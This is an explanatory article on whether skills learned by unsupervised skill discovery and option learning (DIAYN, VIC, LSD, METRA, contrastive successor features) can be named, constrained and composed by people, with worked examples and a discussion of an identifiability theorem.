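# Interpretability of skills found by unsupervised skill discovery and option learning

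## Skills, options and latent actions without given meanings

Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent practises in an environment without a task to solve and learns behaviours that nobody specified beforehand, such as walking forwards, turning or falling over. In option learning, a related family, the agent often does have a task and divides its own solution into reusable pieces. Researchers want these behaviours because long tasks can be easier to learn when the agent chooses among whole behaviours instead of single motor commands. The learned behaviours are usually labelled with a number or a list of numbers instead of a name, so a person has to run one and watch to find out what it does.

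The interpretability of skills learned without given meanings depends on whether people can give the behaviours names that still fit in new situations, rule out the behaviours they do not want, and chain the rest together without surprises. The same problem arises for video models that infer an action vocabulary from unlabelled footage.

### From motor commands to skills

For a robot arm at a table with a cup on it, the *state* is the information the robot acts on at a given moment, such as its joint angles and the cup's position. An *action* is what it does next, such as applying a set of forces at its joints. After each action, the environment passes into a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number that scores the outcome. The reward might be 1 once the gripper holds the cup and 0 until then. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions based on states. It can fix one action for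 each state or give every action a probability, written π(a|s) (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The agent, here the robot, looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over time, where later rewards usually count for somewhat less than early ones.

A robot that works this way makes many decisions a second, and a log of them would be page upon page of joint forces. The options framework, which Sutton and colleagues proposed in 1999, groups these small decisions into larger ones. An *option* has three parts:

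- an initiation set, the states where the option may start (for grasping, those with the cup within reach);
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination function, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state (for grasping, it should jump to 1 when the gripper holds the cup).

An option is more than a label, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the framework extends ordinary reinforcement learning. A higher-level policy, the meta-controller, chooses which option runs next.

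*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) of hierarchical reinforcement learning, the field that covers options and skills, also uses grasping as an example. In its walk-through, the learning system first picks out grasping as a useful subgoal and sets up a reward for holding the object. Then it trains a policy on that reward and works out where the option should start and stop. The option's purpose is clear because the goal came first. Many discovery methods don't start with a goal, so the options they find have no obvious name.

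They instead use a *skill code*, z. A *skill* is a policy, written π(a|s,z), run with z fixed at one value. One neural network can hold many skills this way, so the arm does one thing when z = 1 and another when z = 2. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines a skill in these terms and adds that it should change the environment in a consistent way. A skill becomes an option once it has a set of start states and a stopping rule. Klissarov and colleagues note that most methods that train skills to be distinguishable simply let every skill start anywhere and stop it after a fixed number of steps.

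Papers sometimes use "skill" to mean the code z itself rather than the behaviour it produces. The distinction matters because people need to understand the behaviour, and how much the code reveals about it depends on the kind of code. If z is a goal, a program or an English sentence, it already has some meaning. If z is a point in a continuous space, training may at least make nearby points produce similar behaviour. But when z is a bare index or a random draw, and the system learns to recover it from what the agent did, Klissarov and colleagues observe that training only requires different codes to produce distinguishable behaviour.

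### Mutual information, with two skills

The usual measure of "can tell apart" is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For skill codes Z and visited states S it is

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a coin flip decides which of the robot arm's two skills runs, and an observer sees only whether the gripper ends up on the left or right half of the table. Before looking, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about which skill ran, the same as for any fair coin flip. If skill 1 always ends on the left and skill 2 always on the right, the gripper's position identifies the skill, so the mutual information between skill and position is 1 bit. If both skills end on the left 50% of the time, the position gives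 no information about which skill ran, and the mutual information is 0.

Now let skill 1 end on the left in nine runs out of ten, and skill 2 on the right in nine out of ten. An observer who guesses from the gripper's position will be right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.53 bits. (With natural logarithms, which Eysenbach and colleagues use, the maximum for two skills is 0.69 instead of 1.)

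Swapping the two codes leaves the result at 0.53. The measure does not depend on which code goes with which skill, so a high score does not show that code 1 means "left". It does not depend on distance either. An arm that twitches a centimetre to either side of the midline scores the full bit, as does an arm that sweeps from one end of the table to the other. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them different in a way that matters to a person. Their method, DIAYN, bases its training signal on mutual information and has the skills act as randomly as possible to push them apart.

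### Codes inferred from video

A video of a hand lifting a cup shows what changed from frame to frame but not the commands behind the change, so a latent action model has to infer a code for it, using two networks. The inverse model takes two frames a moment apart and produces a code for what changed between them, the *latent action code*. The forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training reduces the prediction error, so the forward model, as *ELA* (2026) describes it, makes sure that the code is sufficient to predict what comes next. The inverse model could make this prediction trivial by packing the whole second frame into the code. Several models prevent this by replacing each code with the nearest entry in a limited list, which *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (2026) describes as an information bottleneck.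 Codes can also stay continuous, and the formulation in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) allows either. Many recent models compare visual features of the frames instead of raw pixels, so that a latent action becomes, in the definition of *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), a compact transformation between two sets of features. These choices don't determine which changes end up in the code, a limitation of the reconstruction objective that *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) points out.

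The set of codes that such a model can use is its *latent action vocabulary*. A skill code selects a behaviour that unfolds over many steps, whereas a latent action code summarises a short change that has already happened. A robot cannot execute a latent action code directly, so *ELA* needs a separate decoder to turn latent actions into robot commands. But latent action codes pose much the same problem of interpretation as skill codes, because nothing in the basic training objective ties a particular code to a particular word.

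### The case for skills as an interface

Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchical methods could help people understand an agent, using the example of a robot that has to find its way through a building. The forces at its joints are very hard to interpret, but a plan to "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" is much easier. People could follow the robot's decisions at that level and correct them, so the survey suggests that hierarchical methods could provide an interface for alignment, the effort to keep AI systems doing what people intend. Hundreds of motor steps may also shrink to a handful of decisions, few enough for a supervisor to read and object to before the robot carries them out.

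The survey limits the claimed benefit to hierarchical algorithms that produce interpretable behaviour, which not all of them do. It also warns, by analogy with programming, that adding a layer of abstraction can give a broader picture but hide important details.

The concession matters because the stairs example relies on skills that already have names. A plan written as "skill 3, then skill 11" would be just as short, but the supervisor would learn nothing from it. The survey's review of discovery methods supports this. It lists interpretability as a separate benefit for only two families, those that learn from the task's reward and those that mark subgoals in recorded trajectories, and not for the family that maximises mutual information. According to the survey, methods that use large language models should generally produce more interpretable behaviour because they draw on human knowledge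 and work through natural language.

Saulières reaches a similar conclusion in a survey of explanation research, noting that hierarchical reinforcement learning was originally meant to improve performance and generalisation, not to explain policies. Of the 20 hierarchical works Saulières groups under interpretable policies, 12 focus on interpretability. Four of those 12 describe their policies with readable symbols or sentences, and another three use a planner to compose the high-level policy from symbolic actions. So in at least seven of the 12, the readable part of the policy comes from symbols or language. This count covers only what researchers have tried, so it does not show that unnamed skills must stay opaque, but it does mean that hierarchy alone accounts for little of the interpretability.

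### Naming, constraining and composing

Interpretability is too broad to test all at once, so it helps to split it into three questions, each of which an experiment could answer for a particular set of skills.

One test of a skill's name is whether a person who knows only the name can predict what the skill will do from a new state. Suppose a robot arm began every training run at the middle of the table, and skill 7 always took the gripper to the left edge, where there is a lamp. "Move left", "go to the left edge" and "go to the lamp" all fit every video of the skill, and they imply different behavior only when someone moves the lamp or starts the arm somewhere else. A label that somebody chose after watching a few clips is therefore weak evidence of what the skill does until it has also predicted the skill's behavior from some unfamiliar starting points. This matters in practice because,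 according to Klissarov and colleagues, most methods based on mutual information learn skills that are tied to specific training states and do not carry over to related places the agent has not seen. A variant called Relative Variational Intrinsic Control rewards skills for the characteristic change they cause, so names like "move left" should suit its skills better.

**Constraining** skills means excluding behaviour that people do not want. If the codes that select skills form a finite list, people can remove the code that produces the unwanted behaviour, provided no other code produces it too. This does not work with a continuous code, because there is no list and the neighbours of a bad code may behave just as badly. In the options framework, an initiation set limits where an option can start, so it could forbid a robot arm from grasping a cup while a person's hand is near it. Methods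 that let every skill start anywhere do not use this limit. An initiation set also governs only the start of an option, and the hand may arrive a second later. The alternative is to build the limit into training so that no code produces the behaviour. A designer could do this without naming the codes or knowing what they do, for example by barring the arm from one corner of the table under every code.

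Understanding each skill in a sequence is not enough to predict what the sequence will do. For example, if a "grasp" skill stops on a timer and the cup has slipped, the "lift" skill that follows will raise an empty gripper, even though both skills ran as designed. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, makes the general point that an option's termination cannot establish that it had its intended effect. For two options to work in sequence, the first has to end in a region from which the second can succeed. Small failures also add up. If five skills each hand over correctly 90% of the time and their failures are independent, they will complete the whole sequence only 59% of the time.

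Skill chaining, one method in the survey by Klissarov and colleagues, trains options to follow one another. It works backwards from a goal, and each new option learns to reach the states from which the previously learned option is likely to succeed. This requires a goal and some initial way of reaching it, such as an exploration policy or a set of demonstrations. Most other methods discover their skills first and try to sequence them afterwards.

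## DIAYN: skills that only need to be told apart

DIAYN, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns skills before anyone sets a task. It trains two neural networks together. The policy π(a|s,z) chooses actions given a state s and a skill code z, and the discriminator q(z|s) estimates the probability that each code led to a given state. Apart from a bonus for random actions, the agent's only reward comes from the discriminator, without human feedback. Each code therefore comes to represent whatever behaviour lets the discriminator identify it.

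### One episode, step by step

1. The system draws a code z from a list, such as the numbers 1 to 50, with the same probability for each. This distribution, p(z), never changes.
2. The policy acts with that z for the whole episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps in the paper's experiments.
3. At every state the discriminator gives a probability for each code, and the policy receives the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z), where z is the code that the system actually drew.
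4. The discriminator trains on the visited states, with the true code as the right answer. The policy trains to collect more reward.

The two networks cooperate, since both do better when skills are easy to recognise. The discriminator receives only states, not actions, because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a gripper squeezes a cup that doesn't move.

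The reward depends on how sure the discriminator is and on how many codes there are. With natural logarithms it comes to:

| Probability given to the true code | Reward with 2 skills | Reward with 50 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sure and right) | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.22 |
| 0.02 | −3.22 | 0 |

When the discriminator cannot tell the skills apart, it gives every code the same probability, which is 0.5 with two skills and 0.02 with 50, and the reward is zero. The table also shows that the reward does little to discourage near-duplicates when there are many skills. With 50 skills, the agent already receives 3.22 of the possible 3.91 per step, or 82%, when the discriminator has narrowed the answer down to two codes. Separating those last two skills adds only 0.69.

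Although the term −log p(z) is the same for every skill, Eysenbach and colleagues keep it because it stops the reward from going below zero as long as the discriminator does at least as well as chance. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would do best to end the episode quickly. The hopper, a one-legged simulated robot whose episodes end when it falls, could do this by falling immediately.

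### The objective behind the reward

The full objective has three terms:

I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S).

The first is the mutual information between states and codes. The second is the randomness of the actions when all the skills are mixed together, and the third is how much an action reveals about the code once the state is known. Writing out the two mutual informations gives

(H[Z] − H[Z|S]) + H[A|S] − (H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z]),

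and H[A|S] cancels, which leaves

H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z].

H[Z] is already as large as it can be, because every code is equally likely. The discriminator's reward pushes H[Z|S] down, so that a state leaves little doubt about the code. The true probability of a code given a state can't be computed, so training uses the discriminator's estimate instead, which gives a lower bound on the real objective. The last term, H[A|S,Z], favours skills that act as randomly as possible. It comes from soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that rewards the policy for randomness, and the paper gives it a weight of 0.1.

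DIAYN rewards skills for acting randomly because a random skill must keep well away from the states that other skills visit to stay recognisable. Otherwise, a stray move could land it among them. In a test with a point moving in a box, a small weight on randomness produced skills that travelled far but left large areas unexplored. A larger weight spread the skills out, but too large a weight made them hard to tell apart.

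### Why every code gets the same share of practice

DIAYN's closest predecessor, *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), also rewards an agent for skills that a network can identify, though its network receives only the last state of each run. VIC can learn the distribution over codes, so that it picks a skill more often when that skill earns a high reward. The skills that are already easy to recognise then get most of the training, and the rest have little chance to improve.

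Eysenbach and colleagues reproduced this by making p(z) proportional to e^ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to the right code. If two skills average −0.1 and −1, the first is sampled 71% of the time and the second 29%, and the gap can then widen. They measured the effect with the effective number of skills, e^H[Z], which is 50 when 50 codes are equally likely and 5 when only five are used, all equally often. Learning p(z) cut this number by a factor of about ten. The result applies only when p(z) is learned, which isn't the case in every form of VIC. Gregor and colleagues kept the distribution uniform over 30 options in their gridworld test.

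This kind of collapse makes the list of skills misleading, because a person can still try all 50 codes, but most of them select behaviour that has barely been trained. A fixed p(z) prevents this, but it doesn't guarantee that the 50 codes produce 50 behaviours different enough to deserve separate names.

Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, trained DIAYN, VIC and a method of their own, and all three did poorly when they started with many codes. They got better results by starting with a few codes and adding more whenever the network gave the right one a probability of about 0.86. With this approach, a simulated point learned hundreds of behaviours that the network could tell apart. They caution that the extra codes may only divide the same behaviours more finely. Other researchers have stopped using a list of codes. *Divide, Discover, Deploy*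 (2025), for example, reports good results with codes that are sets of proportions adding up to one.

### Two skills on a square grid

Eysenbach and colleagues work out one case exactly, in which an agent with two skills moves up, down, left or right on an N × N grid. They treat episodes as infinitely long, so the time the agent takes to reach each region can be ignored. If the agent visits every cell in the top half equally often under skill 1, and every cell in the bottom half equally often under skill 2, any cell it occupies identifies the skill. H[Z|S] is therefore 0, and the first two terms of the objective add up to log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two skills.

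A left/right split scores the same. So does either split with the codes swapped, which makes four solutions:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | H[Z] − H[Z\|S] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | top | bottom | 0.69 |
| B | bottom | top | 0.69 |
| C | left | right | 0.69 |
| D | right | left | 0.69 |

The randomness term doesn't distinguish the four solutions either. Each skill has to avoid crossing into the other's half, which makes its actions slightly less random in the cells along the border. By the paper's calculation, the loss is at most log 4/(2N), or 0.17 on a 4 × 4 grid and 0.007 on a 100 × 100 grid. On a square grid, the border between the halves is N cells long whichever way it runs, so all four solutions lose the same amount.

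The two kinds of tie affect naming differently. A person can fix swapped codes by watching both skills and relabelling them, although the labels don't carry over to the next training run. The tie between top/bottom and left/right is more serious. If training ends in solution A, no relabelling will produce a skill that goes left, even though training reached a perfect score. Someone who needs "left" can only change the set-up or train again, which may still not produce it. Later work on identifiability examines when training can remove some of this freedom.

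The shape of the environment can partly determine how skills divide the states. A 10-by-20 grid can be split in two with a border of 10 cells or one of 20, and the split with the shorter border scores higher. For the same reason, a border at a doorway, with one skill in each room, scores well. "The left room" and "the right room" would then be reasonable names for the skills, and they would come from the building's layout. Which code gets which room would still vary from run to run.

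### What people saw when they watched

Eysenbach and colleagues identified what the skills did on simulated robots by watching them. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but none of its skills moved it in a straight line.

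The captions in the DIAYN paper describe some of the ant's skills as moving right, left, up or down. These names fairly describe where the ant ends up, but not the path it takes. In a narrow corridor, an ant using the "move right" skill could still curve into the wall.

One name may also fit many codes. In a task where a cart has to keep a pole upright, several skills succeed, some by holding still at different points on the track and others by swaying back and forth. "Balances the pole" describes all of them, so removing one of these codes would not remove the behaviour. Half-cheetah skills that run on the spot, flop on their nose or do backflips all get about −100 on the standard running task, so scores can't replace watching the skills.

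These are also the robots on which the method did well. Later tests support the paper's concession that skills can be distinguishable without differing in a way that matters to people. Achiam and colleagues found that their DIAYN skills moved around less than the original ones, which they attributed to a different learning algorithm. They also found that DIAYN tended more than the other two methods to settle into a fixed target state. A simulated hand learned to point and to bring thumb and forefinger together, but it also learned poses that would be painful for a person. In many runs, a simulated toddler with a much more complex body learned only a handful of behaviours, and those looked extremely unnatural.

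Their explanation is that the movements people find natural are a tiny part of everything a complex body can do, and the objective doesn't favour them. The agent can satisfy the objective by dividing a narrow range of states among the codes. The problem persists in newer methods. According to *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), the skills that METRA, a leading method, learns for bodies with many joints still don't amount to meaningful behaviour.

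Better training would not necessarily help. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies the exact optimum of a five-state example. From the start state, the agent can either read an unknown fact about its world or step into one of two empty states. Two skills are perfectly recognisable if each steps into a different empty state. If both read the fact, they reach the same state and the discriminator can't tell them apart. Every optimal pair of skills therefore reads the fact with a probability of at most one half. The objective rewards stepping into an empty state, which only signals which skill is running, as highly as it rewards finding something out.

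The skills DIAYN learns also depend on where the agent starts. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, calculate that with N skills a familiar state can give a reward of up to log N, while a state the agent has never visited gives none, so the agent has little reason to go further than its first random movements took it. They tested a version of DIAYN without the randomness term in two corridors of the same shape, starting the agent in the centre of one and towards the left of the other. The resulting skills were completely different, so a person who had named the skills in one corridor would have to name them afresh in the other.

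### Choosing what the discriminator sees

Designers can narrow the possible meanings of skills by hiding part of the state from the discriminator. The discriminator then computes q(z|f(s)) instead of q(z|s), where f selects certain features. For the ant, Eysenbach and colleagues set f(s) to the centre of mass. The discriminator therefore cannot distinguish two skills that differ only in how the ant holds its legs, and that difference earns no reward. Skills must take the body to different places to be told apart, so names that refer to places or directions are more likely to fit. The change also improved results when a higher-level controller used the skills to navigate.

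This restriction applies only to the differences between skills. The ant may reach its usual spot upright or on its back, and the discriminator receives the same centre of mass either way. A designer also can't use f(s) to request particular values of a feature. Campos and colleagues point out that f(s) can encourage movement but can't limit the skills to certain directions. If f(s) is the horizontal position, going left is rewarded as much as going right. Their own method lets the designer specify which states the skills should cover, and in a branching maze it learned skills only on the side they specified.

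Giving the agent actions that already have names also narrows what a skill can mean. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly that picks one of seven movements every tenth of a second: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Each DIAYN skill is then a pattern of choosing among these seven. The researchers ran nine skills for 30 minutes each and measured the turning bias of each run, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns. A fly that turns right twice as often as left scores 0.69. The nine skills covered more of the range of biases found in nine real flies than the other methods tested did.

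"Turns right twice as often as left" is a good description because anyone can check it by counting turns. It is clear because of the seven movements and the measure that the researchers chose, while the code is still arbitrary. The researchers also took the measurements with the simulated fly's vision and smell switched off, to match the experiment with real flies. The simulated fly was trained among obstacles and odours, where the same skill may make it turn differently.

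### Finding a skill from a demonstration

A person can also select a skill without using names, by demonstrating the behavior they want. Eysenbach and colleagues give the discriminator the states recorded in a demonstration. For each code z, they multiply the probabilities q(z|s) across those states, then choose the code with the largest product. With two skills and three states, suppose the discriminator gives skill 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The product is 0.216 for skill 1 and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014 for skill 2, so the system runs skill 1.

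The paper tested this on four half-cheetah behaviours. The chosen skills imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on the face, but not doing a handstand. In a larger test with 600 demonstrations on simpler control tasks, the discriminator's score predicted how closely the chosen skill would follow the demonstration. The paper suggests that where safety matters, a user could decline to run a skill with a low score.

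This counts as naming in a limited sense. The person supplies the meaning ("do this") and the discriminator finds the matching code, which saves watching all 50 skills. But the method always returns a code, even for a handstand that no skill can do. The score doesn't reliably reveal such failures, because the probabilities add up to one across the skills. A high score means that one skill fits much better than the others, and the best of 50 bad matches can still score high. The 600 demonstrations were an easy test of this, since they came from another training run of the same algorithm and so resembled what DIAYN skills do. The product also ignores order, so shuffling the recorded states would select the same code. A match with one recording also doesn't show what the skill will do from a new starting point.

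### The same idea in language models

In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Eysenbach, apply the idea to language models. They put the word "Strategy" and a number from 1 to 5 in front of a maths problem, and reward the model both for correct answers and for choosing words that depend on the number. The aim is to get five different attempts at each problem. For one model, Qwen 2.5-7B, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose to 93.0%, against 89.8% with the reward for correctness alone. The effects of the numbers could be partly described. In a Llama model, number 1 gave chaotic answers that often referred to themselves, 2 gave clean step-by-step solutions, 3 began by retelling the problem, 4 was long-winded, and 5 was much like 2. A Qwen model's strategies included answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax. These descriptions are mostly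 of style, and Shah and colleagues observe that differences in wording tend to reflect formatting or paraphrase more than distinct ways of solving a problem. Some differences were hard to describe, and in some failed runs the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each number, which was enough to tell them apart. Adding a reward for differences in meaning often made training unstable. Shah and colleagues add that asking for algebra or geometry in the prompt is a more efficient way to get interpretable strategies.

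## Contrastive successor features: what training can recover without labels

DIAYN gets the same perfect score whether its two skills divide a grid into top and bottom or into left and right, so a high score doesn't show what the skill codes mean. Several later methods tie each code to a direction of movement, which leaves far fewer possible meanings. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) proves an identifiability theorem for one of them, contrastive successor features (CSF). Under the paper's assumptions, the features that CSF learns match the true state of the environment up to a linear map. A person could then work out that map from a few labelled movements.

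### Why mutual information allows so many solutions

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trace the problem to the fact that mutual information stays the same under any transformation of the states that can be undone. Shrinking, mirroring or stretching a map of the positions a robot visits under each code doesn't change how well each position identifies the code, as long as no two positions merge. A robot arm can therefore score as much for a twitch as for a sweep across the table.

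The objective therefore has infinitely many optima, and training tends to settle on an easy one to reach. Park and colleagues argue that this usually means simple, static skills. When they trained DIAYN on the ant with continuous codes and the full state, the ant learned to hold different poses on the spot. The discriminator could identify the code from the joint angles, so the objective did not require walking. Giving the discriminator only the ant's position does produce walking, but Park and colleagues object that someone must then choose the features in advance, and that the agent neglects every skill that doesn't involve moving to a different place.

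### Tying codes to distance and direction

Their own method, LSD, uses a network φ that turns a state into a short list of numbers, its *features*, with as many numbers as the code has. Suppose a discriminator guesses the code from the change in features between the first state of a run, s₀, and the last, s_T. If its errors follow a bell curve, its score is, up to a constant,

−½‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖² = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² − ½‖z‖².

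The dot product (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z is large when the features change a lot and in the direction of z. The next term penalises large changes, and the last doesn't depend on what the agent does. LSD keeps only the dot product. On its own, φ could inflate that without limit by multiplying its outputs, so LSD adds a Lipschitz constraint, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. The features can then move far only if the state does. Adding up the changes step by step gives a reward for each step from s to s′:

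(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

An ant that holds a pose earns nothing, because its features don't change. DIAYN would pay it at every step for being recognisable.

Nearby codes also tend to get similar behaviour. If z turns by 10 degrees, a movement that pointed exactly along the old code still earns 98% of the reward (the cosine of 10 degrees). DIAYN's numbered codes have no such neighbours, so knowing what skill 7 does doesn't help predict what skill 8 does.

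Park and colleagues plotted the paths of their simulated robots on the floor and coloured each path by the direction of its code. The ant travelled far from the start in almost every direction, and the humanoid also learned to walk or run in many directions. Nearly all the other methods kept the ant close to its starting point unless the researchers chose features by hand. A person can see from these plots which way each code sends the robot.

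LSD's continuous codes are readable partly because they mainly produce travel, with little variety. With 16 discrete codes instead, the ant learned five ways of moving about, six rotations, three poses and two flips, which a person would have to name one at a time. Discrete codes also bring back a risk of collapse, because every skill could earn reward by running to the same distant spot. Park and colleagues had to centre the codes on zero to prevent this.

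Distance also depends on how the state is represented. LSD's constraint uses the Euclidean distance between state vectors, so Park and colleagues rescale the dimensions to keep those with large scales from dominating. This distance means little for camera images. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another. In practice, METRA requires the features of consecutive states to differ by at most 1.

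With only two features, METRA uses them to encode the changes that take the most time steps to make. For the ant, these are changes in its position on the floor, because it can change the pose of its legs in a few steps. Under simplifying assumptions, Park, Rybkin and Levine prove that METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, with distances measured in time. Their four-legged robot and humanoid learned to travel in many directions from camera images alone, which none of the earlier methods in the comparison managed. The researchers had coloured the floor so that the images would show the robot's position.

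METRA's codes thus reflect how long changes take in the environment, which may not be what a person cares about. A two-number code would contain little about where the ant puts its feet, for example. Time is also an awkward distance when a change is hard to reverse, because the shorter of the two directions limits how far apart METRA's features can be. Knocking a cup off a table takes a moment and putting it back takes much longer, but the features for the two states have to stay close together.

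With either method, a person can choose a code z by supplying a goal state g, without needing names for the codes. The system computes φ(g) − φ(s), where s is the agent's current state, scales the difference to a suitable length and uses the result as z. It can repeat this from any state the agent reaches.

When training draws codes equally from all directions, it still doesn't determine the rotation of the features and codes, because rotating them all by the same angle leaves every dot product and length unchanged. The code (1, 0) may take the ant north in one training run and south-west in the next. But a rotation is much easier to undo than an arbitrary stretching of the map.

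### How CSF trains

METRA's success seemed to count against mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, disagree. They show that METRA's way of learning features closely approximates maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and a pair of consecutive states, I(S,S′;Z). They then built CSF, a simpler method that uses this bound directly:

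1. The system draws a code z from the surface of a sphere of radius 1, with every direction equally likely. For a two-number code, the sphere is a circle. The policy acts with that z for the whole run.
2. The feature network φ learns to match each step to the code that produced it. The probability it gives to a code is q(z|s,s′) = p(z) e^((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z) / E[e^((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)], where E averages over codes z′ drawn at random. Training is *contrastive* because it compares the right code with others, 256 at a time in the experiments.
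3. The policy receives the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.
4. Another network predicts the *successor features*, the total change in features that will follow an action, with later changes counting for less. The dot product of this prediction with z estimates how good the action is.

Suppose there were only four codes, pointing north, south, east and west, and a step changed the features by one unit in the direction of the east code. The exponentials would be e¹ for east, e⁰ for north and south, and e⁻¹ for west, which gives east a probability of 53%. A change of three units would raise it to 91%, so longer movements in feature space make the code easier to identify.

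Zheng and colleagues left the denominator of q out of the policy's reward, and when they put it back, CSF failed to discover skills. Performance also collapsed when they replaced the dot product with a single network that takes both states, or with either of two formulas based on distance. On six simulated tasks, CSF did about as well as METRA overall, exploring much more with a robot arm and less with the four-legged robot.

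### What the theorem guarantees

The agent may receive the true state s or only an observation o of it, such as a camera image. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best possible CSF features satisfy

φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s),

where A is a matrix that stays the same in every state. If the true state contains a forward position and a sideways position, the features contain mixtures of the two in fixed proportions.

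A short argument shows why. Let vᵢ be the direction in which code zᵢ tends to move the true state, and let κ measure how tightly the movements cluster around that direction. After ideal training, the network's odds between any two codes match the true odds. Taking logarithms gives

(φ(o′) − φ(o))·(zᵢ − zⱼ) = κ(s′ − s)·(vᵢ − vⱼ).

The right-hand side is linear in the change of state. With enough different codes, these equations uniquely determine the change in features, so it must also be linear in the change of state. The dot product is essential because without it the left-hand side could be any function of the features.

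Reizinger and colleagues state the assumption with vᵢ equal to zᵢ, so each code points in the direction of its own movement in the true coordinates. Taken literally, this would make A just a change of scale. But training doesn't favour any particular rotation, so a trained policy may well settle on directions vᵢ that differ from the codes by a rotation, and the argument still works in that case.

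The theorem rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | Grounds for it in CSF |
|---|---|
| The codes have length 1, and every point in the space is a weighted sum of them with weights that add up to 1 | Holds with near certainty for enough random codes |
| Under each code, changes in the true state have length 1 and cluster around the code's direction in a bell-like shape (a von Mises–Fisher distribution) | Empirical only |
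| Over all codes together, changes in the true state point in every direction equally often | Empirical only |
| Each change of state identifies one code | An informal argument from the reward |
| The network uses a dot product, is flexible enough and reaches the best possible solution in training | The dot product is part of the design; reaching the best solution is assumed |
| The observation depends continuously on the state, and no two states look the same | Trivial if the agent receives the state; plausible for images |

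There is little empirical support for the two assumptions about how the state changes. Reizinger and colleagues cite histograms by Zheng and colleagues that show the expected shapes, but these come from METRA, not CSF, and from a single robot, the ant, with two features. They also describe learned features, whereas the theorem's assumptions are about the true states. If the true state changes did have a length of 1, an ant's state would change by the same amount at every step, whether it was sprinting or standing still.

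Two other entries in the table are hard to satisfy together. A von Mises–Fisher distribution gives every direction some probability under every code, so a change of state can make one code the most likely but can't rule out the others. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, though Zheng and colleagues' agents receive three frames at a time, which helps.

### Randomness and diversity

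Reizinger and colleagues call a policy *diverse* if an ideal observer could always infer the code from two consecutive states. They prove that a maximum-entropy policy, which chooses every action with equal probability whatever the code, isn't diverse and can't maximise CSF's reward. Under this policy, the average change in features is the same for every code. Because the codes point equally in all directions and average to zero, the average reward is zero, while a policy that changes the features in the direction of its code gets a positive average reward.

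The lemma is evidence that randomness is a poor measure of diversity, because DIAYN's bonus for random actions would erase the differences between skills if taken to its limit. It is weaker evidence that a small bonus does harm, since it covers only the limit, and DIAYN's point-in-a-box test suggests that a moderate bonus helps. CSF has such a bonus too, as Zheng and colleagues list automatic entropy tuning among its settings.

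### Tests on simulated robots

To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues trained CSF on the half-cheetah, the ant and the quadruped, a four-legged robot, with the true state as input. They also trained it on the quadruped from camera images alone. They then fitted the best linear map from the learned features to the true state and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the true state that the map accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1.

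The fits were strong wherever the agent received its state as input. The paper plots the scores over training, on axes that run from about 0.9 to 1 for the half-cheetah and the ant and start lower for the quadruped. When the quadruped agent received images instead, its features still matched its state well, but the *changes* in features matched the changes in state only moderately. This is a weakness because the theorem's main equation and the reward both concern the changes.

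The image test is also more informative, because a network that receives the true state can score a perfect 1 by copying its input. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge this, but say it isn't obvious that copying would also satisfy CSF's objective. However, to help identifiability, they gave the network skip connections, which carry the input past some of its layers and make copying easier. An average score can also hide failures. If 28 of the ant's 29 state variables scored 1 and the other scored 0, the average would still be 0.97.

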